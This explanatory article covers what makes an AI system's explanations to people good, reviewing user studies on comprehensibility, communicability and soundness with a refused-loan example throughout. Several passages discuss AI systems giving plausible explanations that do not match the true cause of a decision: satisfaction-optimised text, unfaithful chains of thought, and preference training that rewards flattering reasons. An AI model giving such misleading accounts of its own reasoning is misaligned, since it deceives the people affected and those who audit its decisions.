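# Requirements for good explanations to humans: comprehensibility, communicability, soundness, and the danger of optimising for satisfaction

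## What people ask of an explanation from a machine

An explanation from an AI system is an account, meant for a person, of why the system reached a decision or gave an answer. The field that studies how to produce such accounts is called explainable AI. It dates back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from hand-written rules and could list the rules behind a medical diagnosis. Systems that learn from data are harder to explain because nobody wrote their rules, and explaining them is more pressing because banks, employers and hospitals use them to make decisions about people.

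In an example from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a bank's system refuses a woman's loan application. The bank tells her this is because she has no collateral, meaning nothing of value that it could take if she stopped paying. The book points out that giving this reason commits the bank, so she can fairly expect the loan if she comes back with collateral.

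This refusal is ordinary. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes sample refusal notices for lenders, and the checklist in its *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes "Value or type of collateral not sufficient". A lender may not tick the closest matching box if it names a factor the lender did not use. But the lender need only name the factor, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the applicant has lived at her address for too short a time.

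Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, imagine a much worse explanation, in which the bank tells the applicant that the algorithm output a "no". This is true, and they allow that it may even be a reason, but it gives her no more insight than "because I said so" gives a child who wants a second piece of candy.

### When people want a reason

People don't ask for an explanation of most machine decisions. Sreedharan and colleagues address the objection that Facebook's software makes millions of recommendations and no user demands an explanation for them. They argue that people want an explanation when a system's behaviour departs from their mental model, meaning what they believe about how the system works and what it will do. The behaviour need not be wrong, since a toddler who plays the best move in a chess game also surprises people. People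 also ask for explanations less as their mental model improves and as their trust grows.

In a small survey, people were more likely to want an explanation of a robot's action the more it surprised them. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, gave 33 volunteers from universities a picture of a kitchen robot and short descriptions of chores in which it did something unexpected. The volunteers rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6), which would raise a 50% probability to about 77%. The volunteers also rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation. Those that picked out the circumstances behind the action averaged 4.4 out of 5, against 3.9 for a long list of the robot's beliefs and 1.5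 for a bare statement of the action. Because the survey recorded a few academics' reactions to written stories, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

The loan applicant has more at stake than someone watching a robot load a dishwasher, and she may want either of two quite different things. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate them. If she accepts the refusal, she wants recourse: what should she change to get the loan next time? If she thinks the refusal is a mistake, she wants to contest it, and for that she needs evidence. They name three kinds that should move a lender by its own standards:

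- the lender held wrong information about her;
- it overlooked a fact that would have settled the matter in her favour;
- other models, with equally good support, disagree about her case.

The explanation "no collateral" is fairly useful for recourse but not very useful for contestation. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the organisation's control over what goes into an explanation, and proposes giving affected people a right to rerun the decision with altered inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information that is enough to start a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. The first is a lower standard, and "no collateral" could meet it for an applicant who owns her house outright.

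European law tends to emphasise people's ability to contest decisions. In an Austrian case, a mobile operator turned a customer away because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit standing too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. People who get what they applied for may ask for less explanation, as *The explanation dialogues* (2025) points out, but they too may want to check that the decision was lawful and accurate.

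Explanations also help people teach a system and find its faults. A system can only estimate what someone wants, and a stated reason gives that person something definite to correct. Sreedharan and colleagues recall that Facebook's software asked some users who had watched a video of a Black man whether they would like more videos of primates. The prompt was egregious, but it exposed an error that could have gone unnoticed if the software had added such videos to people's feeds without asking.

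### Who is asking

The same refusal looks different to the developer who built the system, the loan officer who works with it and the applicant. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, went through more than 100 publications to collect what each group wants. (They add two more groups, the managers who decide to install a system and the regulators who set the rules.)

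Developers want to verify that the system works as intended and to make it more accurate. They will tolerate technical detail to do so, which is why Sreedharan and colleagues think that ease of understanding matters less for them. A loan officer knows lending but usually not the software. She needs to know when to rely on it, because she will recheck everything if she trusts it too little and accept its errors if she trusts it too much. She sees the system's decisions every day and can learn their patterns, whereas a loan applicant may encounter it only once. The applicant mainly wants to know whether the decision was fair, for instance whether her sex or ethnicity counted against her.

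Langer and colleagues point out that an explanation can enable someone to judge whether a system is fair, but someone still has to fix any unfairness it reveals. They also note that most of the publications they collected claim that explanations meet these needs without testing whether they do.

### Five requirements

Sreedharan and colleagues set out five requirements for an explanation that a system gives a person. The examples of failed explanations below all concern the refused loan.

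| Requirement | What it asks | A loan explanation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | The recipient can follow the explanation without undue mental effort. | The bank sends her all 400 factors in its calculation, with their weights. |
| Customisation | The form and level of the explanation suit this recipient. | The bank forwards its loan officers' shorthand: "Unsecured tier, DTI over cap." |
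| Communicability | The explanation is easy to pass on, which usually requires a shared vocabulary. | The bank hands her forty old applications and tells her that hers is like them. |
| Soundness | The stated reason is really the reason for the decision. | The bank cites missing collateral when her postcode decided the matter. |
| Satisfaction | The recipient is content with the explanation. | The bank tells her that the algorithm output a "no". |

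Comprehensibility, customisation and communicability all concern how well an explanation suits its recipient, and they overlap. The officers' shorthand would be clear to a colleague but is hard for the applicant to follow, so the mistake is sending it to her. Doctors adjust for their audience without much thought when they explain a diagnosis differently to patients and to peers.

Communicability concerns the means by which an explanation is exchanged. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish between explanations that point at something both parties can see and explanations that use words or other symbols. Pointing works for a patch of an image but becomes unwieldy for a long sequence of events, which is why basketball players say "pick and roll" instead of replaying the video. A system that has learned from data may sort applications by patterns that have no such term.

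Soundness is a different kind of requirement because it concerns how the explanation relates to the decision. The applicant cannot check this by reading the explanation, since it takes tests on the system itself. Sreedharan and colleagues describe soundness as a guarantee that the decision will change if the reason given for it turns out not to hold. The law requires something similar. US notices must give the factors actually used, and the European judgment, in a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, refers to the procedure and principles "actually applied".

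### Satisfaction as a requirement and as a danger

Sreedharan and colleagues include satisfaction on their list but warn against pursuing it, because users can be satisfied with a misleading explanation that matches what they want to hear. They imagine a company that meets its duties under EU data-protection law by using GPT-3, a program from 2020 that writes fluent text, to produce plausible explanations that people will probably like. They conclude that a system should not learn, end to end, what kind of explanation makes users happy.

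This argument is not based on an experiment, but it does not contradict the list. An explanation that is too hard or poorly suited to its recipient will probably annoy her, so her complaints are useful evidence of a problem. Her satisfaction is much weaker evidence that the explanation is sound, because a flattering explanation can also satisfy her.

Besold and Uckelman give satisfaction a stronger role, making it one of four conditions for an explanation. They start from the idea that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. A car may be red because of the wavelengths it reflects, because somebody painted it, or because its owner likes red, but each reason explains the colour only to a person who wanted that sort of answer and can act on it. The explanation must communicate effectively, so that the user understands it and can adapt what she does next. It must be sufficiently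 accurate. It must also be sufficiently truthful, but it need not be perfectly truthful, since a doctor may spare a patient details that would only worry her. Finally, it must quiet the user's "epistemic longing", which means giving her the impression that her search for an explanation has succeeded. Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient.

A comforting falsehood would also fail Besold and Uckelman's conditions, because it is untrue. Their conditions differ from the European court's standard when the bank gives the applicant a clear and true account of the refusal but she still feels that nobody has answered her. Under their conditions, she has not received an effective explanation. They accept that nobody can decide for another person whether something explains. This is awkward for a bank with a legal duty to explain. The court's standard avoids the problem, because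 a dissatisfied customer can still understand and challenge a decision.

Besold and Uckelman set aside the question of how much truth is sufficient. But a developer can easily ask a user whether she feels her question has been answered. Developers who work from their list of conditions therefore have a ready-made measure of satisfaction but none of truth, and will probably give satisfaction more attention.

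In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) consider a service robot that does something odd and a user who asks why. They think an explanation she is likely to understand or accept may be better than the true one, as long as it plausibly fits the behaviour she is likely to see. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they insist on the true reason. They also concede that the user may be unable to tell whether the explanation she received is the true one.

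### Where the explanation comes from

The kind of explanation she receives depends a good deal on how the system works. A decision tree is a sequence of simple questions. If the bank used one, the first question might have been whether she had collateral, and the second whether her income was above the threshold. Answering no to both would have led to a refusal. That path through the tree produced the decision, so the bank can use it as the explanation.

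A neural network offers no such path. It calculates its output using numbers it acquired in training, often millions or billions of them, and printing them all would not help the applicant understand the bank's decision. Developers therefore often produce an explanation afterwards, from outside the network. LIME, a widely used method, feeds the network many slightly altered versions of the application, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around that one case. The explanation given to the applicant describes this simple model. Sheh and Monteath call this post-hoc rationalisation, and they warn that in general nobody can know where it departs from the system's real behaviour without probing further.

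Language models can write their own explanations. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next; GPT-3 is an early example. Given the loan application, a language model will return a decision and a fluent paragraph about collateral. An explanation written by the model that gave the answer is called a self-explanation. Many models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer, called a chain of thought. This text can look just like the path through the decision tree, but it comes from the same opaque arithmetic as the answer, and nothing in how these models work guarantees that it records what drove the decision. Besold and Uckelman use the term "communicating black box" for a system that gives its user symbols to reason with while its inner workings stay hidden.

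Developers add preference training because learning to predict text does not by itself produce a helpful assistant. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the answers people choose. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores what the language model writes, and training adjusts the language model to raise those scores. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs of answers.

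When those answers contain explanations, preference training comes close to what Sreedharan and colleagues warned against. People who compare two explanations of a refused loan can judge which is clearer, kinder or more convincing, but they cannot see what caused the refusal. If the real reason was the applicant's postcode but people prefer the explanation "no collateral", training makes explanations like the one they preferred more likely.

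## Comprehensibility: how much explanation a person can take in

A refused applicant who receives all 400 factors in the bank's calculation would have to combine far more than she can keep in mind, even if every number is right. Psychologists call the mental effort a task takes its cognitive load. Much of the limit comes from working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that it has room for about seven items. An item can be large if the person already knows it as a unit. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI, NSA (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*).

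Some AI researchers have built Miller's number into their programs. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that learned rules for chess endgames and limited each definition to seven, plus or minus two, clauses. Chess experts had struggled to understand the large decision trees that other programs produced. But what counts as one item depends on what the reader already knows, so a cap of seven doesn't settle how long an explanation can be, and researchers have to measure the load it puts on the reader.

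Researchers usually measure how hard an explanation is to understand by timing people as they answer questions about it, counting their errors, or asking how hard the task felt. A common questionnaire for perceived difficulty is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which includes ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. All of these measures can be misleading. People who give up may answer quickly, so times mean little without accuracy. People told to be accurate will slow down on a hard explanation instead of making mistakes, so error counts can miss the difficulty. Ratings reflect boredom and annoyance as well as difficulty.

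### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues timed people as they worked through sets of if-then rules. The rules were about invented aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. Participants saw an alien's circumstances, some rules about what it likes to eat and a recommended meal, and had to say whether the meal fitted the rules. In one question, it is the weekend and the alien is coughing. One rule defines "windy" as coughing or checking the news, and another states that the alien likes fruit and grains when it is windy on a weekend, so a meal of fruit and grains fits. A parallel version used medicines instead of meals.

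The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could change one thing at a time, and recruited 600 people online. Lage and colleagues report a larger study by the same group, with 900 recruits. This time participants also had to work out a recommendation for themselves, or decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference. The table shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer, across the meal and medicine versions.

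| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Naming the new concepts instead of spelling them out each time | 11.8 to 15.3 | 7.9 to 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

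In both studies, new concepts made explanations much harder to process, while repeated conditions added little difficulty. Some of the smaller effects could be due to chance, including those of outcome terms in the earlier study and repetition in the later one. The effect of extra lines in the later study was statistically reliable in only one of its two versions.

The researchers had expected naming a concept to save time, and were surprised that it slowed participants down. The example of CIA, FBI and NSA is different because many readers already know those abbreviations, whereas a participant had to learn that "windy" meant coughing or checking the news, use it for one question and then forget it. Lage and colleagues cite earlier research in which concepts that people recognised sometimes sped them up. A bank that defines a "residential stability index" to shorten its next sentence is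 therefore probably making its letter harder to read.

Complexity had little effect on accuracy in either study, probably because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which reduced the samples from 600 to 452 and from 900 to 367. They wanted to remove people who were rushing for the payment, but they must also have removed some who couldn't understand the rules. The response times in the table therefore come from fairly capable readers. Difficulty ratings mostly rose with response times, although Lage and colleagues warn that online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner and may dislike anything that slows them down.

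The difficulty depended on the question as well as the rules. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change in circumstances would make a difference than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A refused loan applicant faces the harder question when she wonders whether collateral would get her the loan.

### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

The alien studies tested whether people could apply an explanation. People also need to notice when the system is wrong, and an explanation can make that harder. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four online experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a statistical model. The model added up fixed amounts for an apartment's features, such as $350,000 per bathroom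 and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions predicted the same price, with one exception. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, and those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model guessed worst, even though they had everything they needed to calculate the answer. The eight-feature group also made the worst price estimates, but this comparison was not one of the hypotheses registered in advance.

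People who could see the workings of a simple model didn't follow its predictions more closely than people given a complex model whose workings were hidden. For ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see how the model worked corrected this price less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth.

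The harm did not occur in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned there was a model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, but disappeared when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from what was odd about the apartment. The effect of the red message fits this explanation. However, the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two amounts are not much to take in. People who can see how a price was calculated may instead check the arithmetic and stop there. The researchers' suggested remedies make sense under either explanation. A system could flag unusual cases, ask people for their own judgement first, and hide its workings until they ask to see them.

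Detail can also make people trust a system too much. Lage and colleagues mention a study of software that advises doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short explanations or none at all prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

The visible workings still helped the researchers, who used them to find apartments that the model would misprice. This would have taken much more work if the workings had been hidden. A developer looking for faults can benefit from detail that hinders a layperson pricing one apartment.

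### Fuller and truer explanations

A small study of a music recommender suggests that a shorter explanation is not always safer, although these experiments might imply that it is. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) played recommended songs to 17 people with no background in computer science. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had chosen it. The system found artists by looking for people with similar tastes among 200,000 listeners, then used votes from 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would like.

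Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of the explanations. An explanation is sound in their sense if each statement in it is true of the system. A sound explanation can still omit the real reason for a decision, as when a bank truthfully lists several minor factors but leaves out the deciding one. Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. "Truth" and "fullness" are less confusing names for the two.

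The researchers made explanations less true by describing a single decision tree that imitated the 100 trees, or a rule based on one feature, such as loudness. They made explanations less complete by showing fewer of the similar listeners and leaving out the system's confidence and an overview of how its stages fitted together. Each participant received one of four combinations. The researchers scored people's mental models from 0 to 10 by subtracting their incorrect statements from their correct ones.

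Three of the four best scores came from people who received the fullest and truest explanations. The researchers had expected a medium amount of both fullness and truth to work best, but most people in that group scored near the bottom. People who received the true account of the 100 trees voiced about twice as many doubts and questions as the others (7.0 against 3.3 per person), and those who received it without the fuller context ended up with some of the worst mental models.

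Complete but unsound explanations did better, with the second-best average score. People who received them thought they were well worth the effort, but trusted them least and found them more mentally demanding. One participant could not understand why the explanation kept going back to loudness. An oversimplified reason can evidently take more mental effort to follow when it doesn't fit the case being explained.

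Each group had four or five people, so one unusually keen participant could change the results. The fuller explanations also contained different information, so the amount of explanation may not be what helped. Half of the people who referred to the overview described the recommendation process correctly, the highest rate for any part of the explanation. Only two people mentioned the system's confidence.

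The setting probably mattered too, since these participants had up to two hours and a researcher asking them questions. A loan applicant reading one letter has neither, though a loan officer might find it worthwhile to spend an hour learning how the system works.

### When an explanation leaves a learner worse off

Ai and colleagues try to state formally how much explanation a learner can use. They measure an explanation's effect by what people can do afterwards without help:

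effect = accuracy after studying examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

A negative effect means that the explanation did harm. They conjecture that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window" with two limits.

The limit on learning treats the learner as someone searching through all the sets of rules that the explanation might mean. The largest search that a group of people can manage is

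B = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where n is the number of rules that everyone in the group can take in, m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of basic concepts and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. If the explanation calls for a bigger search than B, the conjecture predicts harm. In their experiment m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2. People who can take in two rules can then search 1,024 possibilities, and people who can take in four can search about a million.

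The limit on use concerns the work of applying the rules, which is estimated by counting the symbols a person has to process. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each square, and finding a legal move on it takes 34. If applying the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem with only the minimum knowledge of the game, the conjecture predicts no benefit.

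The researchers first tested explanations of ordinary noughts and crosses on three groups and found no consistent effect, partly, they thought, because adults already know the game. They then disguised it as a game about capturing islands and resources. All participants practised on nine positions and saw the right answers. Half also received explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned. The main analysis covers 58 online participants with middling initial scores, 29 who received explanations and 29 who did not.

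The explanations helped in positions that a player could win in two moves (p = 0.028). The short rule for these positions is to make two pairs that each need one more piece and leave the opponent with none, which saves the player from imagining every reply. In positions that took three moves to win, people did worse after the explanation than before it (p = 0.005). That rule expands into seven clauses, for which the formula gives about 34 billion possibilities, and nobody who tried to describe the strategy described it well. Ai and colleagues think that people learned part of the rule and were misled by it. When a single move would win, the explanation made no detectable difference, since applying it was no easier than looking at the board.

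This pattern fits the cognitive window but is a weak test of the formula. The researchers used what participants in the same experiment wrote to estimate how many rules people could take in, so they had no independent prediction to check. A separate analysis of nine students was inconclusive. The finding that a correct explanation can make people worse at a task doesn't depend on the formula, though it too needs repeating with more people and other tasks.

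### Reasoning that trains models well and tires people

Language models now produce explanations far longer than seven clauses in their chains of thought. Developers use these chains both to show users how a model reached its answer and to train smaller models. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the same text suits both purposes.

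The researchers took questions about which events happened at the same time, each with a passage of facts, and collected chains of thought from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. A second language model turned these into summaries of under 100 words and into explanations written after the fact. For comparison, an algorithm assembled traces by picking the relevant facts out of each passage, which makes them verifiably correct. The researchers trained four small language models on each kind of text. For each kind, they also asked 25 people to read five examples and rate them, using the NASA-TLX items for workload.

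| Kind of text | Result of training on it | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's chain of thought | Best for three of the four models | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary | In between | 4.54 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Explanation after the fact | In between | 4.28 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Verifiably correct trace | Among the worst | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

The text that trained models best was the hardest for people to read. Its score of 3.46 out of 5 is above the midpoint, so readers were not completely lost, but they found the reading tiring and frustrating. The study collected ratings and did not test what people understood, so readers of a short, tidy trace may feel they follow it better than they do.

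Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought to improve models and write separate explanations for users. Separate explanations would save users much effort, but they would also add a step between the user and the process that produced the answer. A summary that is pleasant to read can leave out important parts of the reasoning.

### Is a complete proof the best explanation?

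One objection to keeping explanations short is that if an explanation should be true and leave nothing out, the ideal would seem to be a proof, in which every step follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. A computer can check a proof, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it. The high ratings for verifiably correct traces support this objection, and the music study seems to as well, since the fullest and truest explanations did best there.

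But the verifiably correct traces answered questions that depend on one or two facts, so they could be both complete and short. Completeness helped much less when there was more to include. People had everything they needed to reproduce the eight-feature price model's predictions, yet they were worst at predicting its output. The rule for winning in three moves was correct, but players did worse with it. The alien rules contained everything relevant to the answer, yet people struggled to decide whether a change in circumstances would matter.

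A computer can check a proof one step at a time without needing an overview, but a person who does the same may reach the end without knowing what the conclusion depended on. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) report a similar point from the computer scientist Ed Felten, that an algorithm can be well understood and still be too complex for a layperson to grasp clearly.

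A complete proof of the loan refusal would list the 400 factors, their weights, the total and the threshold. With some work, the applicant could confirm that the total fell short, but she still might not know whether to find collateral, pay off a credit card or dispute an error. To help her decide, somebody has to pick out the few factors that matter to her, and they may pick the wrong ones.

The proof is still useful because an auditor's software can check the full calculation and whether the short explanation agrees with it. The applicant then needs only the short explanation. Researchers in automated planning look for the shortest sufficient explanation, and its length depends on what the recipient already believes.

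## Communicability: finding words the system and the person share

Even a short explanation is useless to someone who doesn't know its terms. When a system and a person share no vocabulary, pointing may be the only option. For programs that classify images, this usually means a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affected the decision. If a program labels a photo "cat" and the map highlights the sofa, the user can see that something is wrong without knowing any technical terms.

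Pointing works less well when the decision is a sequence of actions. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of explaining why you took an earlier flight than someone expected. To explain this by pointing, you would have to find the relevant moments in a video of everything the two of you had seen, when a sentence about traffic would be enough. They think people prefer words or other symbols partly because these take less effort to process, even if the listener has to picture the scene.

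A replay shows what happened but not which part of it mattered. If a video game character walks left and dies, a viewer may not know whether the enemy, the ledge or the timing caused the death.

### Why the interface needs symbols

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems need symbols, such as logical rules, to reason well. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, leave that question open but argue that, either way, systems need symbols to communicate with people.

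They reject two alternatives. They consider having people learn to read the system's internal representations a poor way to design our own future. Exchanging raw data between people and systems, such as images, videos and records of movement, would take far too much effort for complicated tasks. They suggest that the same problem may have led humans to develop language.

The symbols must also be ones that people already understand. A system may form its own abstractions to save computation, but Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect these to match ours. A shared vocabulary would also let people give the system advice. It is easier to tell a robot "don't carry hot drinks past the children" than to teach it the same rule by choosing between pairs of videos.

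The researchers still leave room for pointing. In EXPAND, a system from the same group, a person names the objects that matter in a scene, and object-recognition software highlights the matching regions for the learning program to use.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it is most convincing for tasks that people already discuss in words, such as lending. Kambhampati and colleagues also want each symbol to be grounded, which means linked to something in the system's own representations or the data it receives. Language models write in ordinary words, but that alone does not meet this requirement, because a model can write "no collateral" without anyone having established such a link.

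### Answering "why not?" in Montezuma's Revenge

In a chapter of their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a method for building these links, with the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as the example. The character starts on a high platform and has to reach a key on the left of the screen. The program's plan is to climb down, jump over a skull on the ground, climb a ladder and take the key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why the character doesn't walk left instead of jumping.

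The program can try the user's plan in its simulator and find that the plan fails. But the program may represent the game as the contents of the console's memory, which would mean nothing to the user. The method takes four steps to produce an answer in the user's terms.

1. **Collect concepts.** The user lists facts that seem relevant, such as "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "skull on the left".
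2. **Train classifiers.** For each concept, the user supplies examples of game states in which it is true and others in which it is false. A classifier learns from these to detect the concept, so the system can translate any state of the game into a list of the user's concepts.
3. **List the suspects.** The method assumes that each action has preconditions, meaning facts that must all be true for it to work. Walking left failed beside the skull, so at least one of its preconditions was false there. Every concept that was false at that moment is a suspect.
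4. **Run trials.** The system samples other states near those in the two plans and tries walking left in each. If the action works while a suspect is false, that suspect cannot be a precondition, and the system crosses it off.

Suppose the possible preconditions for walking left are "holding the key", "on a ladder" and "no skull on the left". In one trial, the character walks left along the top platform, without the key and away from any ladder. This eliminates the first two, and the system can answer that walking left requires no skull on the left, but there is one.

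A similar search handles plans that would work but cost more. In the book's example, the game has an added attack move, and the user asks why the character doesn't attack the skull. The system looks for the lowest cost of attacking in any sampled state with a skull on the left. It can then reply that attacking in that situation costs at least 500, compared with 20 for its whole plan.

Trials are limited and classifiers make mistakes, so the system also calculates how confident it should be. If the classifiers are perfect, each successful trial in which a suspect is true changes the odds that it is a precondition as follows:

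new odds = old odds ÷ p

Here p is the fraction of sampled states in which the concept is true. Suppose the probability starts at 50%. If the concept is true in half the states, one successful trial raises the probability to 67%. If it is true in 99.9% of them, the trial barely changes the probability, because the concept would almost certainly have been true anyway.

This happened when *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on four failed plans from the game. The search found the right precondition each time, but its confidence averaged only about 50% for the three plans on the first screen, compared with 86% for the fourth. The preconditions for those three were facts like "no skull on the left", which are true in most states. The search identified them mainly by eliminating the other concepts on its list, which is reliable only if the list includes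 the right one.

For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers wrote the list themselves. They used scripts that read the game's memory to produce about 600 positive examples of most concepts and twice as many negative ones. Few users would have the patience to do this by hand. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest building databases of common concepts for each field, which many systems could share.

The researchers collected concepts for two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, from thirteen students who played the game and described what seemed relevant. The students produced 25 distinct concepts for one version and 38 for the other. The researchers discarded four descriptions they could not understand, so even people who have just played the same simple game do not always share a vocabulary.

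### Do people find these explanations useful?

In one of two kinds of user study, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues showed 20 students a failed plan from Montezuma's Revenge with two explanations. One named the missing precondition, and the other identified only the failed action and the state in which it failed. Nineteen preferred the explanation with the precondition, although it was longer. They rated its completeness at about 3.5 out of 5, and the few who commented generally wanted to know more about the rules of the game.

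Another 20 students compared explanations of why a plan in Sokoban cost too much. In the main results table, 16 preferred the explanation that used concepts, but the appendix gives the number as 14, which would not be a statistically significant majority.

The other study measured what people could do with an explanation. Participants played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box, but nobody told them this. If they pushed too early, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. One group read which precondition was missing, while the other saw a saliency map of where an AI player would focus, with the switch among the highlighted areas.

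| | Missing precondition (23 people) | Saliency map (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 44 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 36 | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant, although the researchers excluded 12 of the 60 participants because they didn't report looking at the explanation. This is better evidence than the preferences, because it shows that people could act on what they read. But it doesn't isolate the effect of using words. The written explanation stated the rule players were missing, while the map showed where a program would look, and players had to work out why. A picture of the box with a crossed-out switch beside it might have helped just as much.

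### When the right concept is missing

If the trials rule out every candidate concept, the user's vocabulary is incomplete. The user may have forgotten to mention a concept, so Sreedharan and colleagues propose showing them the state in which the action failed beside one in which it worked, and asking what is true only in the second. The system can keep adding successful examples until they either support the user's answer or rule it out. A saliency map can help by showing the user where to look for the missing concept.

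Finding shared words is harder when the user has never had the concept. The system would have to teach the concept and find a good name for it, and Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no general method for doing this. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest borrowing from tutoring software, especially when a system outperforms people, because human vocabulary may have no words for its best reasons.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the activity inside its network. This counts against a strong version of the claim that a system's own abstractions will not match ours.

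A concept can be detectable inside a network without affecting what the network does. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether AlphaZero used familiar strategic themes by strengthening its internal pattern for a theme while it solved puzzles on that theme. This could improve its results, and the patterns that best captured the theme helped most, which suggests AlphaZero was using at least some of these concepts.

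### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

In the published version of that study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to find concepts that people did not already have and teach them to grandmasters.

The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a pattern in the network's activity that separated them. In mathematical terms, they looked for a list of weights v such that

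v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ is its activity along a rejected one. Many lists could satisfy this condition, so they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave out irrelevant parts of the network. They treated each such list as a candidate concept.

Most candidate concepts were useless for teaching because they were already familiar or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples, and tested it on new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked for novelty by testing whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce a concept better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

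Four grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts between them. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
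|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

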